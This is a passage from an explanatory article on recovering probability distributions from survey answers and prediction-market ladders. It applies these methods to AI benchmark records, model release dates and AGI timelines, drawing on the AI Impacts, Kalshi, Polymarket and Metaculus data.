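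A fitted curve also adds probabilities in the tails that nobody stated. The normal curve gives about a 5% chance that the highest score will be below 1520, which is impossible if a model has already reached 1520.

Adamczewski tested how much such choices matter in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Earlier analyses fitted a Gamma curve to each respondent's three answers about a milestone and averaged the curves. A Gamma curve starts at zero and has a longer tail on the right, and like the normal curve it has only two adjustable numbers. The respondents typed in their answers and never saw the curves.

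The question about when machines will be able to do every occupation shows the difficulty. In the group asked to give years, the median answers were 40 years for a 10% chance, 70 for 50% and 100 for 90%. If these were all one person's answers, a Gamma curve fitted to the first two would give about 83% by year 100 instead of 90%, because the curve has a longer upper tail than the evenly spaced answers imply.

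The earlier analyses chose each curve by minimising squared error, the sum of the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that when a Gamma curve couldn't match all three answers, this method tended to fit two closely and the third poorly, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance to an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The stated odds were 9 to 1 and the fitted odds were several thousand to 1, but the squared error is only about 0.01, the same as for fitting 60% to an answer of 50%.

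Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which for stated probabilities p and fitted probabilities q is

−Σ [p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)].

Compared with a perfect fit, log loss penalises the error at 90% about 26 times as heavily as the error at 50%. Fitting with log loss removed the extreme mismatches, which had affected more than 15% of the Gamma fits.

Adamczewski also fitted curves that pass through all three answers exactly, using software he developed and sells, and tried other standard families of curves. None of these changes made much difference to the combined forecast. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the poor ones had so little effect. The finding is more convincing because it goes against his commercial interest. Curve fitting still matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular respondent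 believed, or who has a single ladder from a market, with no other curves to dilute a bad fit.

### Averaging many people's distributions

The choice between a mean and a median had a much larger effect. This effect is already visible in the raw answers of the respondents whom AI Impacts asked for probabilities by fixed dates.

| Question | Years ahead | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
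| Machines can do every task | 10 | 18% | 10% |
| | 20 | 35% | 30% |
| | 40 | 55% | 50% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 10 | 6% | 0% |
| | 20 | 12% | 2% |
| | 50 | 25% | 10% |

For occupations, most people gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which raised the mean far above the median. From the same answers, the chance within 50 years would be 25% using the mean or 10% using the median. In the fitted curves, the order eventually reverses because, for distant dates, most respondents are nearly certain and a minority of sceptics lowers the mean. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, so it gives a narrower distribution.

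Combining the years that people named, instead of their probabilities, works only with a median, because respondents can name arbitrarily distant dates and a few enormous answers dominate a mean. The mean answer for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 1,310 years, against a median of 20. For occupations, the mean was about 784,000 years.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme opinions more influence. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%. This is an advantage only if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to. The geometric mean also fails when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did, because a single such answer determines the result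 regardless of the others.

Adamczewski chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it improved on the mean. The median is convenient because taking the median of the probabilities at each date gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates at each probability. The mean is better when a minority may know something the majority doesn't, because the median ignores how far the minority's answers are from the middle.

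A combined curve doesn't show how much people disagree. Adamczewski's preferred version combines the questions on tasks and occupations and gives a 20% chance by 2048. The middle half of the individual curves ran from 1% to 60% for that year, but the combined figure would also be 20% if everyone said 20%. Publishing that range alongside the combined curve shows the disagreement in a survey. A market price can't be broken down this way, since 40% could mean that traders agree on 40% or that they are split between believers and sceptics.

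### How well recovered distributions perform in economics

The best evidence on recovering distributions from threshold answers comes from economic statistics, where the same question recurs every month and researchers can check dozens of results. No comparable study has tested distributions recovered from AI ladders.

Angelini used Kalshi's threshold contracts on monthly US inflation. The sample has 522 snapshots, taken between 30 days and one hour before the inflation figures were published. Of these, 282 are for headline inflation and 240 are for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. A typical snapshot had only four or five intervals, so these ladders were about as coarse as the one for Math Arena. Angelini subtracted neighbouring prices and repaired contradictions by truncate-and-rescale. He then compared the mean of each distribution with simple forecasts based on past inflation.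 The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points. This measure of typical error gives large misses extra weight.

| Forecast | Headline inflation | Core inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the Kalshi distribution | 0.169 | 0.118 |
| Same as the previous month | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Average of the last three months | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Average of the last six months | 0.274 | 0.111 |

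For headline inflation, the markets' typical error was about 40% smaller than that of the best simple rule. For core inflation, they did slightly worse than an average of the last six months. Core inflation is much steadier, so traders had less to add.

In a second test, of the upper tail, Angelini sorted the snapshots into thirds by the probability they gave to monthly inflation above 0.4%, then counted how often inflation exceeded that level in each third.

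| Third of snapshots | Mean probability, 7 days before | Happened | Mean probability, 1 hour before | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| Middle | 4.5% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Highest | 55.5% | 52.0% | 60.5% | 57.7% |

The highest third was remarkably accurate, but the lowest third was inaccurate. Five of 25 releases exceeded 0.4%, although the distribution recovered a week ahead had given this practically no chance. The tail rule may partly explain the error. If a ladder's top rung is 0.3% and the rungs are 0.1 points apart, placing all the remaining probability at 0.35% leaves none above 0.4%, whatever traders believed. An AI ladder that "ends at 1600" has the same flaw.

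Angelini measured how the tail responds to news, using five different rules for assigning probability within and beyond the intervals. After inflation came in 0.1 points above economists' forecasts, the chance of the next figure exceeding 0.3% rose under every rule, by between 3.9 and 5.7 percentage points. For the higher threshold of 0.5%, the rise was between 1.9 and 4.0 points, so the choice of rule changed the estimate by up to about a factor of two.

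The tails also provided information that point forecasts missed. In 30 cases, an hour before publication, the market's mean was within 0.05 points of economists' forecasts but the market's probability of inflation above 0.4% was in the highest third. Inflation exceeded 0.4% in half of these cases, compared with about a quarter of all releases.

Another of Angelini's tests compares a median with a mean, so it is weaker evidence than it looks for the value of having a whole distribution, which is how Angelini presents it. For headline inflation, an alarm that went off when the chance of exceeding 0.4% was at least 50%, which is the same as a median of at least 0.4%, caught 10 of 13 high readings, with one false alarm. An alarm based on the market's mean caught eight, with no false alarms. The difference was two releases, and the mean depended on where the method had placed the tails.

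Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's forecasts with the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. On the day of publication, the median of Kalshi's distribution missed annual headline inflation by 0.063 percentage points on average, against 0.081 for the consensus. For core inflation and unemployment, the differences were not statistically significant. Kalshi's median on the day before each interest-rate decision since 2022 was always correct. Interest-rate futures were wrong once, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders correctly leaned towards a half-point cut.

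They also tested the shape of the distributions, which those comparisons don't measure. If the distributions are right, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of their distributions. The results for core inflation and interest rates were consistent with this. For headline inflation and unemployment, results fell in the low end somewhat too often, so prices overstated the chance of high inflation and high unemployment. Traders may have been paying extra to insure against those outcomes, and the same could happen on the upper rungs of an AI ladder.

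These studies support the method of subtracting and interpolating, but they give much less support to any particular AI distribution. Trading volume on one of Kalshi's interest-rate meetings came close to 100 million, and its traders could learn from years of similar decisions. The 1550 rung had only $362 in trading volume, and its single outcome was not yet known.

### Between the rungs and beyond the last one

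The three Math Arena prices imply that the chance of reaching 1560 is between 40% and 70%, because 1560 lies between the two upper rungs. Linear interpolation gives 58%, but any value in that range fits the prices equally well. The median could also be 1551 or 1574.

A smooth distribution can therefore hide uneven beliefs. Suppose traders expected about 1552 if no major model came out in the autumn and about 1573 if one did, with little chance of anything in between. These beliefs could produce the same prices, but both the straight line and the normal curve would put substantial probability in the gap. The ladder also could not show which of two close competitors traders expected to set the record. On Arena's November leaderboard, only 28 points separated first place from tenth, barely more than the distance between two rungs.

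The top rung is 1575, so the prices are consistent with any probability from zero to 40% of reaching 1600. They imply a mean of at least 1552 but set no upper limit on it, because a small probability of an enormous score could raise the mean to any level. A more sophisticated curve doesn't help, since every curve that matches the three prices fits the evidence equally well. The only remedy is another rung at 1600 or higher, with enough trading to make its price informative.

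## Reading when an event will happen from several deadlines

A benchmark record will have some value at the end of the year, but a war or a model release may never happen. So a low price for one deadline can mean either that traders doubt the event will ever happen or that they expect it after that deadline.

The US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 shows the difference. One week earlier, Polymarket had 18 open contracts with deadlines that the strike would meet. Yes shares cost more than 50 cents in only eight of them, all with deadlines at the end of March or later. A Yes share cost 20 cents for the 28 February deadline and 75 cents for 31 December. The first price alone suggests that a strike was unlikely, but the two together suggest that one was likely by the end of the year, though not within the week.

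### Separating whether from when

Fan and colleagues split each price into two factors:

F(d) = π × G(d),

where F(d) is the probability that the event happens by deadline d, and π is the probability that it happens by the last deadline in the ladder. G(d) is the probability that it happens by d if it happens by the last deadline at all. To find G(d), one divides the price for d by the last price.

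In the Iran ladder, π was 0.75, so G for 28 February was 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. The contract for 31 March cost 63 cents, which makes G for that date 0.84. Traders therefore thought that if a strike came in 2026, it had a 27% chance of coming within the week, 57% in March and 16% later.

These figures depend on where the ladder ends. If the last deadline had been 31 March, π would have been 0.63 and the chance of a strike within the week, given a strike, would have been 32%. A mistake in the last price also affects every timing figure, because each one is divided by that price.

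### The days between two deadlines

To estimate the chance of an event within the next seven days, one usually has to interpolate. Fan and colleagues assume that an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening on each day between two deadlines. If S is the probability that it hasn't happened by a given date, then for a date s between deadlines a and b,

S(s) = S(a) × (S(b)/S(a))^((s − a)/(b − a)).

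For a date before the first deadline, a is today and S(a) is 1. Suppose that on 21 February the nearest Iran deadline had been 31 March, 38 days away. The 31 March contract cost 63 cents, so S for that date is 0.37. The chance of no strike within seven days is 0.37^(7/38), or 0.83, so the chance of a strike is 17%. The real contract for that week cost 20 cents, so the formula would have come close. A straight line would have given 12%, and someone who took the 31 March price as the chance of a strike in the coming week would have got 63%.

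Nechepurenko's *ForesightFlow* (2026), which looks for signs of leaked information in price movements, uses the same assumption as a baseline, partly because it needs only one number from the data and doesn't presuppose which days are more likely. It is a sensible default, but it can fail badly when people know something about the date.

### How much Polymarket's prices revealed about dates

Fan and colleagues applied the split to 338 geopolitical ladders containing 1,551 contracts. Of these, 282 had recent prices for at least two deadlines on some day, which gave 12,573 ladder-days (one ladder on one day). The prices were rarely out of order, so they needed little repair before the split.

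They measured the information in the prices by the logarithm of the probability the prices gave to the outcome. One bit means the prices gave the outcome twice the probability that a reference forecast did. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score splits exactly into a part for whether the event happened and a part for when. The reference for the first part was how often events with similar deadlines had happened. The reference for the second used the market's own π, spread over the remaining days with a constant daily chance.

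| | Whether | When |
|---|---|---|
| Information per ladder-day | 0.25 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Reduction in log loss | 28% | 9% |
| 95% interval for the reduction | 23% to 37% | −7% to 26% |

About one eighth of the information in the prices was therefore about timing, and the interval for timing includes zero. The interval is wide because the ladders come from only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran, and ladders in the same storyline tend to succeed or fail together.

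The "one eighth" also depends on how often events happen. A ladder-day contributes no timing information if its event never happens, which was true of two thirds of them. Even on the 4,192 ladder-days whose event did happen, prices gave only 0.11 bits of information about the date. That is like putting 27% on the right interval when a constant daily chance would have put 25% on it.

Nearly all the timing information came from days when π was at least 50%. When π was below 20%, the prices predicted the date less accurately than assuming a constant daily chance. In the Iran ladder, traders were wrong in both directions. On 14 January, the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached 78 cents, but no strike came that month. The contract for a strike by 28 February traded near 60 cents on 30 January and had fallen to 7 cents the day before the strike.

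Fan and colleagues also took the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more as the market's implied date, using prices from one day before each of 50 events. In eight cases, no deadline had reached 50 cents. For the other 42, the implied date was a median of 18 days after the event, and only 11 were within three days of it. Some of this error comes from the spacing of the deadlines, since the implied date must be one that Polymarket listed.

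### Warnings from one contract and from the whole ladder

The same study compared two ways of using prices to warn that an event would happen within seven days. The event did happen within seven days on 494 ladder-days, or 3.9%. The first method used the price of the earliest contract with a deadline at least seven days away, which is what a visitor to a single market's page sees. The second used the seven-day probability interpolated from the whole ladder, assuming a constant daily chance. Average precision, in the first row of the table, is the share of warnings that prove right, averaged over stricter and looser standards for giving a warning. Random warnings would score about 0.04.

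| | Single contract | Whole ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.033 |
| Events caught by warnings at 50% or more | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Warnings at 50% or more that proved right | 24.1% | 44.5% |

The whole ladder was only modestly better than the single contract at identifying the dangerous weeks, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.11 for the difference in average precision. The larger gain, in the Brier score, comes mostly from correcting the level of the forecast, because the price of a contract that expires in a month also includes the chance of an event in weeks two to four. A constant daily forecast of 3.9% would have scored about 0.038, much better than the single contract and not much worse than the whole ladder.

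The whole ladder reached 50% before fewer than one event in five, so waiting for that level is a poor choice for a reader who most wants to avoid missing an event. When the warning level was set low enough to catch half the events, 26.5% of the ladder's warnings were right, compared with 21.1% of the single contract's. Using π alone was worst, with an average precision of 0.17. A machine-learning model trained on other ladders did no better than the simple formula.

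### The GPT-6 release ladder

Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* shows Polymarket's ladder for OpenAI's GPT-6 as it stood in about the second week of August 2026. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the split and the constant-chance formula to the ladder's prices, with 11 August as the starting date.

| Deadline | Price | Chance of release since the previous deadline | The same, if release comes by 31 December | Daily chance |
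|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 August | 2¢ | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 31 August | 11¢ | 9% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 30 September | 43¢ | 32% | 38% | 1.5% |
| 31 December | 84¢ | 41% | 49% | 1.4% |

Traders gave an 84% chance to a release by the end of the year. The median date was about 10 October, or 29 September assuming a release in 2026. The December price matters most for the split, but it was the least reliable, with only $287 traded in the previous day compared with $7,800 on the September contract. If the right December price were 74 cents, September's share of the probability would rise from 38% to 43%.

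We can check the interpolation against Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* The formula gives 29% for that date, and the contract stood at 21 cents on 15 August. But the best offers to buy and sell were 20 cents apart and total trading volume was only $10.64, so the two figures hardly conflict.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported. Traders had put the probability of a September launch at 32%. A constant daily chance with the same π would have put it at about 25%, so the prices scored a little under 0.4 bits for timing on Fan and colleagues' measure. Most of that came from the traders' low probability for August. This is weak evidence of skill because it covers only one release.

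The 84% also depended on what OpenAI would name the model. Polymarket's rule required a model called GPT-6 or one recognised as the successor to GPT-5, and it excluded names like "GPT-5.5". Kalshi had separate ladders for the name and for the model, which OpenAI had so far called only Astra. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that on the afternoon before the launch, a contract on Astra's release before 1 October cost 98 to 99 cents, and one on GPT-6's release by the same date cost 87 to 89. Dividing the GPT-6 midpoint by the Astra midpoint gives an 89% chance that OpenAI would call the model GPT-6 if it came out in time. A panel of six AI models that hadn't seen the prices estimated this chance at 39%.

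Earlier that day, the GPT-6 contract for October had fallen as low as 17 cents, then jumped to 83–85 by 12:30, while Astra's contracts stayed at 93 or above. Hari found no new statement from OpenAI to explain the jump. Someone who followed only the GPT-6 ladder could have mistaken the fall for news of a delay.

The assumption of a constant daily chance failed on the same afternoon. Astra's price for a release before 18 September was about 97.5 cents. Under that assumption, the price implies a 28% chance of a release by the end of the next day, but Polymarket's contract for that deadline stood at 85.5%. By then traders had a particular day in mind, and no formula could have recovered it from the price for a deadline two weeks away.

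The release date can be unclear even after a launch. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Polymarket's rule didn't count private access, so the release date under the rule could be later than the launch. A gap of a few days would matter on a ladder with daily deadlines, but usually not on one with monthly deadlines. The distinction between private and public access can also determine whether an event counts at all. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.1, a Kalshi market on the company's next model of that class paid out, but one on a public release did not, because only vetted organisations could use the model.

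### An announcement of AGI

Longer ladders may contain almost no information about dates. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows a Kalshi ladder, apparently from early April 2026, on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved artificial general intelligence. The last column of the table keeps the final price but recalculates the earlier ones from a constant chance of about 14% a year.

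| Announcement | Price | Constant chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 11% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 24% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 44% |

If the announcement comes before 2030, the split gives a 34% chance that it comes before 2027 and a 59% chance that it comes before 2028. Both figures are close to what the 44% alone would give with a constant chance over time, so they add little information about the date. Traders put slightly more probability on 2026 than a constant chance implies, but the difference of four percentage points could easily come from the spread between bids and offers.

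The contract also depends on what OpenAI chooses to say. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. If prices on this ladder rise, it could mean that traders expect better models, or only that they expect the company to use the term more freely.

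### What carries over from wars to AI

The split applies to any event with several deadlines, and so does the warning against reading a distant deadline as a forecast for next week. The finding that prices contain little information about dates is less likely to apply unchanged to other kinds of event, because it comes from events that were often secret or contested until they happened. Fan and colleagues leave those other kinds to future work.

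Their own data show how much the type of event matters. One day before the first public report, the contract for an unscheduled geopolitical event stood at 50 cents or more in only 56% of cases, whereas prices had all 51 central-bank decisions right. Among the unscheduled events, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls but 32 cents for military strikes and for ceasefires. (A language model searched the web for the first report of each event. Some reports may have appeared earlier than the ones it found, which would make prices look quicker than they were.)

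AI releases probably fall between a strike and a central-bank decision. The company picks the day, usually keeps it private for a while and then starts to prepare the public. On 1 September OpenAI said it planned to make Astra available soon. The best bid for a release before 18 September rose from 73 cents the night before to 93 cents by the morning of 2 September. A company can also push the date back. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model in November over concerns about safety and self-improvement. A decision like that can lower the chance of a release by every near deadline while hardly changing the chance of an eventual release.

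Launch plans also make some days much more likely than others. Around the start of July 2026, Orrery's *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 9, 2026?* was priced at 13 cents and its *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 2, 2026?* at 3 cents. If the daily chance of release had been constant, 2 July would have been slightly more likely than 9 July. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July.

Some people know the plan in advance. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. Such bets could make the nearest rungs of an AI ladder more informative. In the geopolitical ladders, however, Fan and colleagues found that adding skilled accounts' recent purchases to current prices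 didn't improve forecasts of events within three days. They estimate that between 1.4% and 3.8% of the accounts they tested had real skill at timing.

Unlike wars and releases, benchmark records follow trends. Suppose traders give a 50% chance that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was 174 in November 2026, will reach 190 by the end of 2027. If the daily chance were constant, the chance of reaching 190 by the end of January would be about 13%. But that would require a gain of 16 points in under three months, more than the index has recently gained in a year. A better method is to forecast the record for the end of January and calculate the chance that it will be 190 or more. This is the same as the chance of reaching 190 by then, because a record can't fall. Release dates still add uncertainty, because the record rises only when someone tests a better model. If the leading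 company holds its next model back for a quarter, the record may not change for that long.

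## Linking the dates of successive milestones

A deadline ladder covers the date of one event, while a milestone chain covers the dates of several successive events, such as the first AI that can do all of a company's programming, the first that can do all of its research, and the first that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Readers often care most about the time between these events. For example, a government that plans to act after the first needs to know how long it will have before the second.

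### The ordering rule

If milestone B can't come before milestone A, then at every date t

P(B by t) ≤ P(A by t),

because A has happened in every future in which B has. The same rule applies to quantiles, so B's 10%, 50% and 90% dates can't be earlier than A's. Comparing medians alone isn't enough. Someone whose median is 2030 for A and 2032 for B, but who gives B a 20% chance by 2027 and A only 10%, has made a mistake that the medians don't show.

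If the definitions of two milestones guarantee that B can't come before A, a consistent forecast can't give B a higher probability than A at any date. For example, an AI that can do all of a company's AI research can also do the programming involved, so the research milestone can't be reached before the programming one. If the order is only likely, B's probability can exceed A's, but by no more than the chance that B comes first. A forecaster who puts that chance at 5% can put B up to five percentage points above A at any date.

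### Why two dates don't give the gap

Suppose milestone A is equally likely to come in 2028 or 2032, and milestone B in 2033 or 2037. If an early A always goes with an early B, the gap is always five years. If an early A always goes with a late B, the gap is either nine years or one. The forecasts for each date are the same in both cases, but someone who needs two years after A to prepare for B will have enough time in the first case and only an even chance of it in the second.

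The two date questions don't measure how the dates move together. Faster growth in computing power might bring both forward. But A could also come early because it was easier than expected, for reasons that don't bring B forward. For example, AI might master programming early because computers can check code automatically, but still be unable to do the parts of research that are harder to check.

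The average dates do at least determine the average gap, which is five years under both beliefs. The median dates don't determine the median gap, and subtracting one from the other to get it is a common error. The table shows three equally likely cases.

| | A | B | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2027 | 2037 | 10 |
| Case 2 | 2029 | 2030 | 1 |
| Case 3 | 2031 | 2032 | 1 |
| Median | 2029 | 2032 | 1 |
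| Mean | 2029 | 2033 | 4 |

The medians are three years apart, but the median gap is one year. The error can also go the other way. With (2026, 2031), (2030, 2031) and (2031, 2036), the medians are one year apart and the median gap is five years.

### Asking about the gap

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters how many months will pass between A and B. They then have to think about the speed of progress after A, which they can ignore when they answer two date questions on different pages. Readers still can't get the median date of B by adding the answer to the median date of A. In the three cases above, that would give 2030 instead of 2032.

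Conditional questions provide more information. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, 40% in 2029 and 30% in 2031, and gives B a 90%, 70% and 30% chance of arriving by 2032 in those three cases. The overall chance of B by 2032 is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.64.

These answers show how the gap depends on when A arrives. But A can arrive in only one of the three years, so two of the three conditional forecasts will never be tested.

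The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a conditional question about a single milestone. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats strong human professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

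Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, and quoting 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI leaves out the condition. These products are approximate, because multiplying the medians of a crowd's answers has the same weakness as subtracting them.

A third remedy is to simulate all the dates together. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the trend in METR's time horizon and estimates when AI could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. It then estimates how much faster research would go, when AI would match the best human researchers at choosing what to study, and when AI would reach superintelligence. Each run of the simulation uses one set of values for the uncertain inputs and produces every date from them, so the milestones are in a consistent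 order within each run. Subtracting one date from another gives the gap between two milestones in that run, and the median of those gaps across runs is a true median gap.

With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, superintelligence followed full automation of coding within one year in 26% of the model's runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland then used his judgement to raise these figures to 30% and 60%, and he also moved the date for automated coding later. He expected coding to be automated later because the model might have unknown flaws and training data might run short. He expected a shorter gap because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing. Someone who saw only the later date for automated coding might have concluded that he expected the later steps to take longer too.

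Adjusting the dates and the gap by hand breaks the link between them, because they no longer come from the same runs. A forecaster can preserve the link by reweighting the runs instead. Counting every run with a gap under three years about twice as heavily as the others would raise the probability of such a gap from 43% to 60%, and the same weights would give new distributions for all the dates. The forecasts may still be inaccurate, since the AI Futures Project based only some of the inputs on data and relied on intuition for the rest.

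### The Metaculus AGI chain

Metaculus has three linked, long-running questions. Two ask when the first "weakly general" AI and the first general AI will be devised, tested and publicly announced. The third asks how many months will pass between a weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Most people would expect general AI to arrive no later than superintelligence.

The table shows the crowd's median forecasts on three days, one per column. The first column comes from *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum discussion. The second comes from the page for Anthony's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the third from a Metaculus list of AGI questions.

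| | Earliest set | Late October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 14 April 2026 | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 |
| General AI | 26 January 2031 | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 |
| Weak AGI to superintelligence | 25.8 months | 32.8 months | 28.1 months |
| First date plus the gap | June 2028 | July 2030 | January 2030 |
| How far this is before general AI | 32 months | 35 months | 10 months |

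Each time, adding the gap to the first date puts superintelligence before general AI. Taking the medians from the same day matters because combining the general AI date from October 2025 with the other two figures from mid-2026 would make the discrepancy 41 months instead of 10.

Participants in the discussion *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* suggested several explanations, including that different people answer the questions. In mid-2026 about 1,800 people had forecast the date of weakly general AI and 1,900 the date of general AI, but only 357 had forecast the gap. At least four fifths of those who forecast the first date therefore did not forecast the gap. If the gap question attracts people who expect AI to improve itself quickly, its median will be shorter than the larger group would give, but nobody has shown that it attracts such people.

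Another participant pointed out that forecasters forget to update their forecasts. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the crowd's date for general AI moved forward by 31 months, while the gap question gained only 25 forecasters. Some of the older answers to the gap question may come from people who have since changed their minds about general AI, although old forecasts count for less in the crowd's median.

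A third participant noted that the median gap needn't equal the difference between the median dates, even if the same people answered all three questions and each of them was consistent. The three cases in the earlier table could be three forecasters, each certain of one pair of dates. Their medians would be 2029 and 2032 for the dates and one year for the gap.

This explanation is enough to account for the mid-2026 figures. Metaculus also published the middle half of each forecast: September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI, and 8.45 to 117 months for the gap. The four equally likely cases below match all three ranges and all three medians, and general AI comes before superintelligence in each case.

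| Weakly general AI | General AI | Superintelligence | Months from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | January 2040 | August 2041 | 180 |
| June 2027 | December 2027 | January 2028 | 7 |
| January 2029 | January 2030 | January 2031 | 24 |
| January 2031 | January 2035 | January 2036 | 60 |

The first case looks contrived because it pairs the earliest arrival of weakly general AI with the slowest progress afterwards. But the figures also fit if the gap is independent of when weakly general AI arrives. Under that assumption, interpolating between the published values gives superintelligence a little over a 40% chance by 8 November 2030, compared with 50% for general AI. Adding the medians gives too early a date because the gap has a long upper tail, with a 25% chance that it exceeds 117 months. The discrepancy of almost three years in October 2025 is harder to explain this way.

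### What the Metaculus questions count as AGI

The remaining explanation is that the definitions don't nest, meaning that an AI could meet the later definition without meeting the earlier one. A weakly general AI has to pass four tests:

- a Turing test (passing for human in conversation) of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver award
- 90% on a set of questions about what pronouns refer to
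- a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The separate criteria for general AI require a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, score highly on a broad knowledge test and on programming problems, and assemble a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car from written instructions.

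The list of tests for general AI has no Atari game and no limit on SAT exams in the training data. A system could therefore pass every test on that list while failing, or never attempting, two of the tests for weakly general AI, so the rules don't guarantee the order that the names suggest.

The Ferrari test matters most for the comparison with superintelligence. Metaculus has defined superintelligence as matching the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, and its examples include physical sports and serving food. Under that definition, a superintelligence should be able to build the car. The robotics explanation therefore works only for forecasters who went by the question's title and thought of superintelligence as purely intellectual. They could reasonably expect it before a robot with such skilful hands.

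The definition of superintelligence counts an AI that could learn or invent the necessary ability within a week, while general AI needs an actual demonstration. The question titles also differ, because superintelligence only has to be "created", while somebody has to test general AI and announce it. A company could in principle create a superintelligence in secret ten months before anyone publicly passes the Ferrari test, and both questions would be settled correctly with superintelligence dated before general AI.

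### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts survey of AI researchers contains a larger discrepancy. Grace and colleagues asked one group when unaided machines would beat human workers at every task, and another when machines would beat them at every occupation. The combined forecasts reach 50% in these years:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
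| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This looks backwards. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one very complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. "Every task" also includes things that aren't part of any job. The occupations milestone should therefore come first or at the same time, and its probability should be at least as high at every date.

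Three of the explanations for the Metaculus discrepancy don't apply here, which leaves the questions themselves. Different people answered about tasks (1,714) and occupations (774), but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so their underlying beliefs should have been similar. Everyone in the 2023 survey replied within the same three weeks of October, so stale answers can't be the cause. The comparison also doesn't involve adding or subtracting medians.

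Only the tasks group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the occupations group may have allowed for wars or other disasters that set research back. But this would explain the whole difference in the 2023 survey only if they expected disruption severe enough to push the 50% date back by 69 years, far longer than any delay the Covid-19 pandemic caused to AI research.

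The questions that came first are a more promising explanation. Before answering about all occupations, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and say when that would happen. Anyone who had just put a difficult job 80 years away could hardly say 25 years for all jobs. The tasks group had instead considered items from a list of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, and respondents expected machines to be able to do most of the tasks on that list within ten years.

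In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that people might also have read the words differently, thinking of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The write-in answers give little support to this idea. The jobs that people most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), and only some of the work of healthcare practitioners depends on manual skill.

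The preprint also suggests that people answered about when employers would actually replace workers, not when machines would be capable of it. Both questions told them to consider only feasibility, but the survey called the occupations milestone "full automation of labor", which sounds like a change in the economy. "Task" may also suggest something narrow with clear instructions, while a job includes working out what needs doing.

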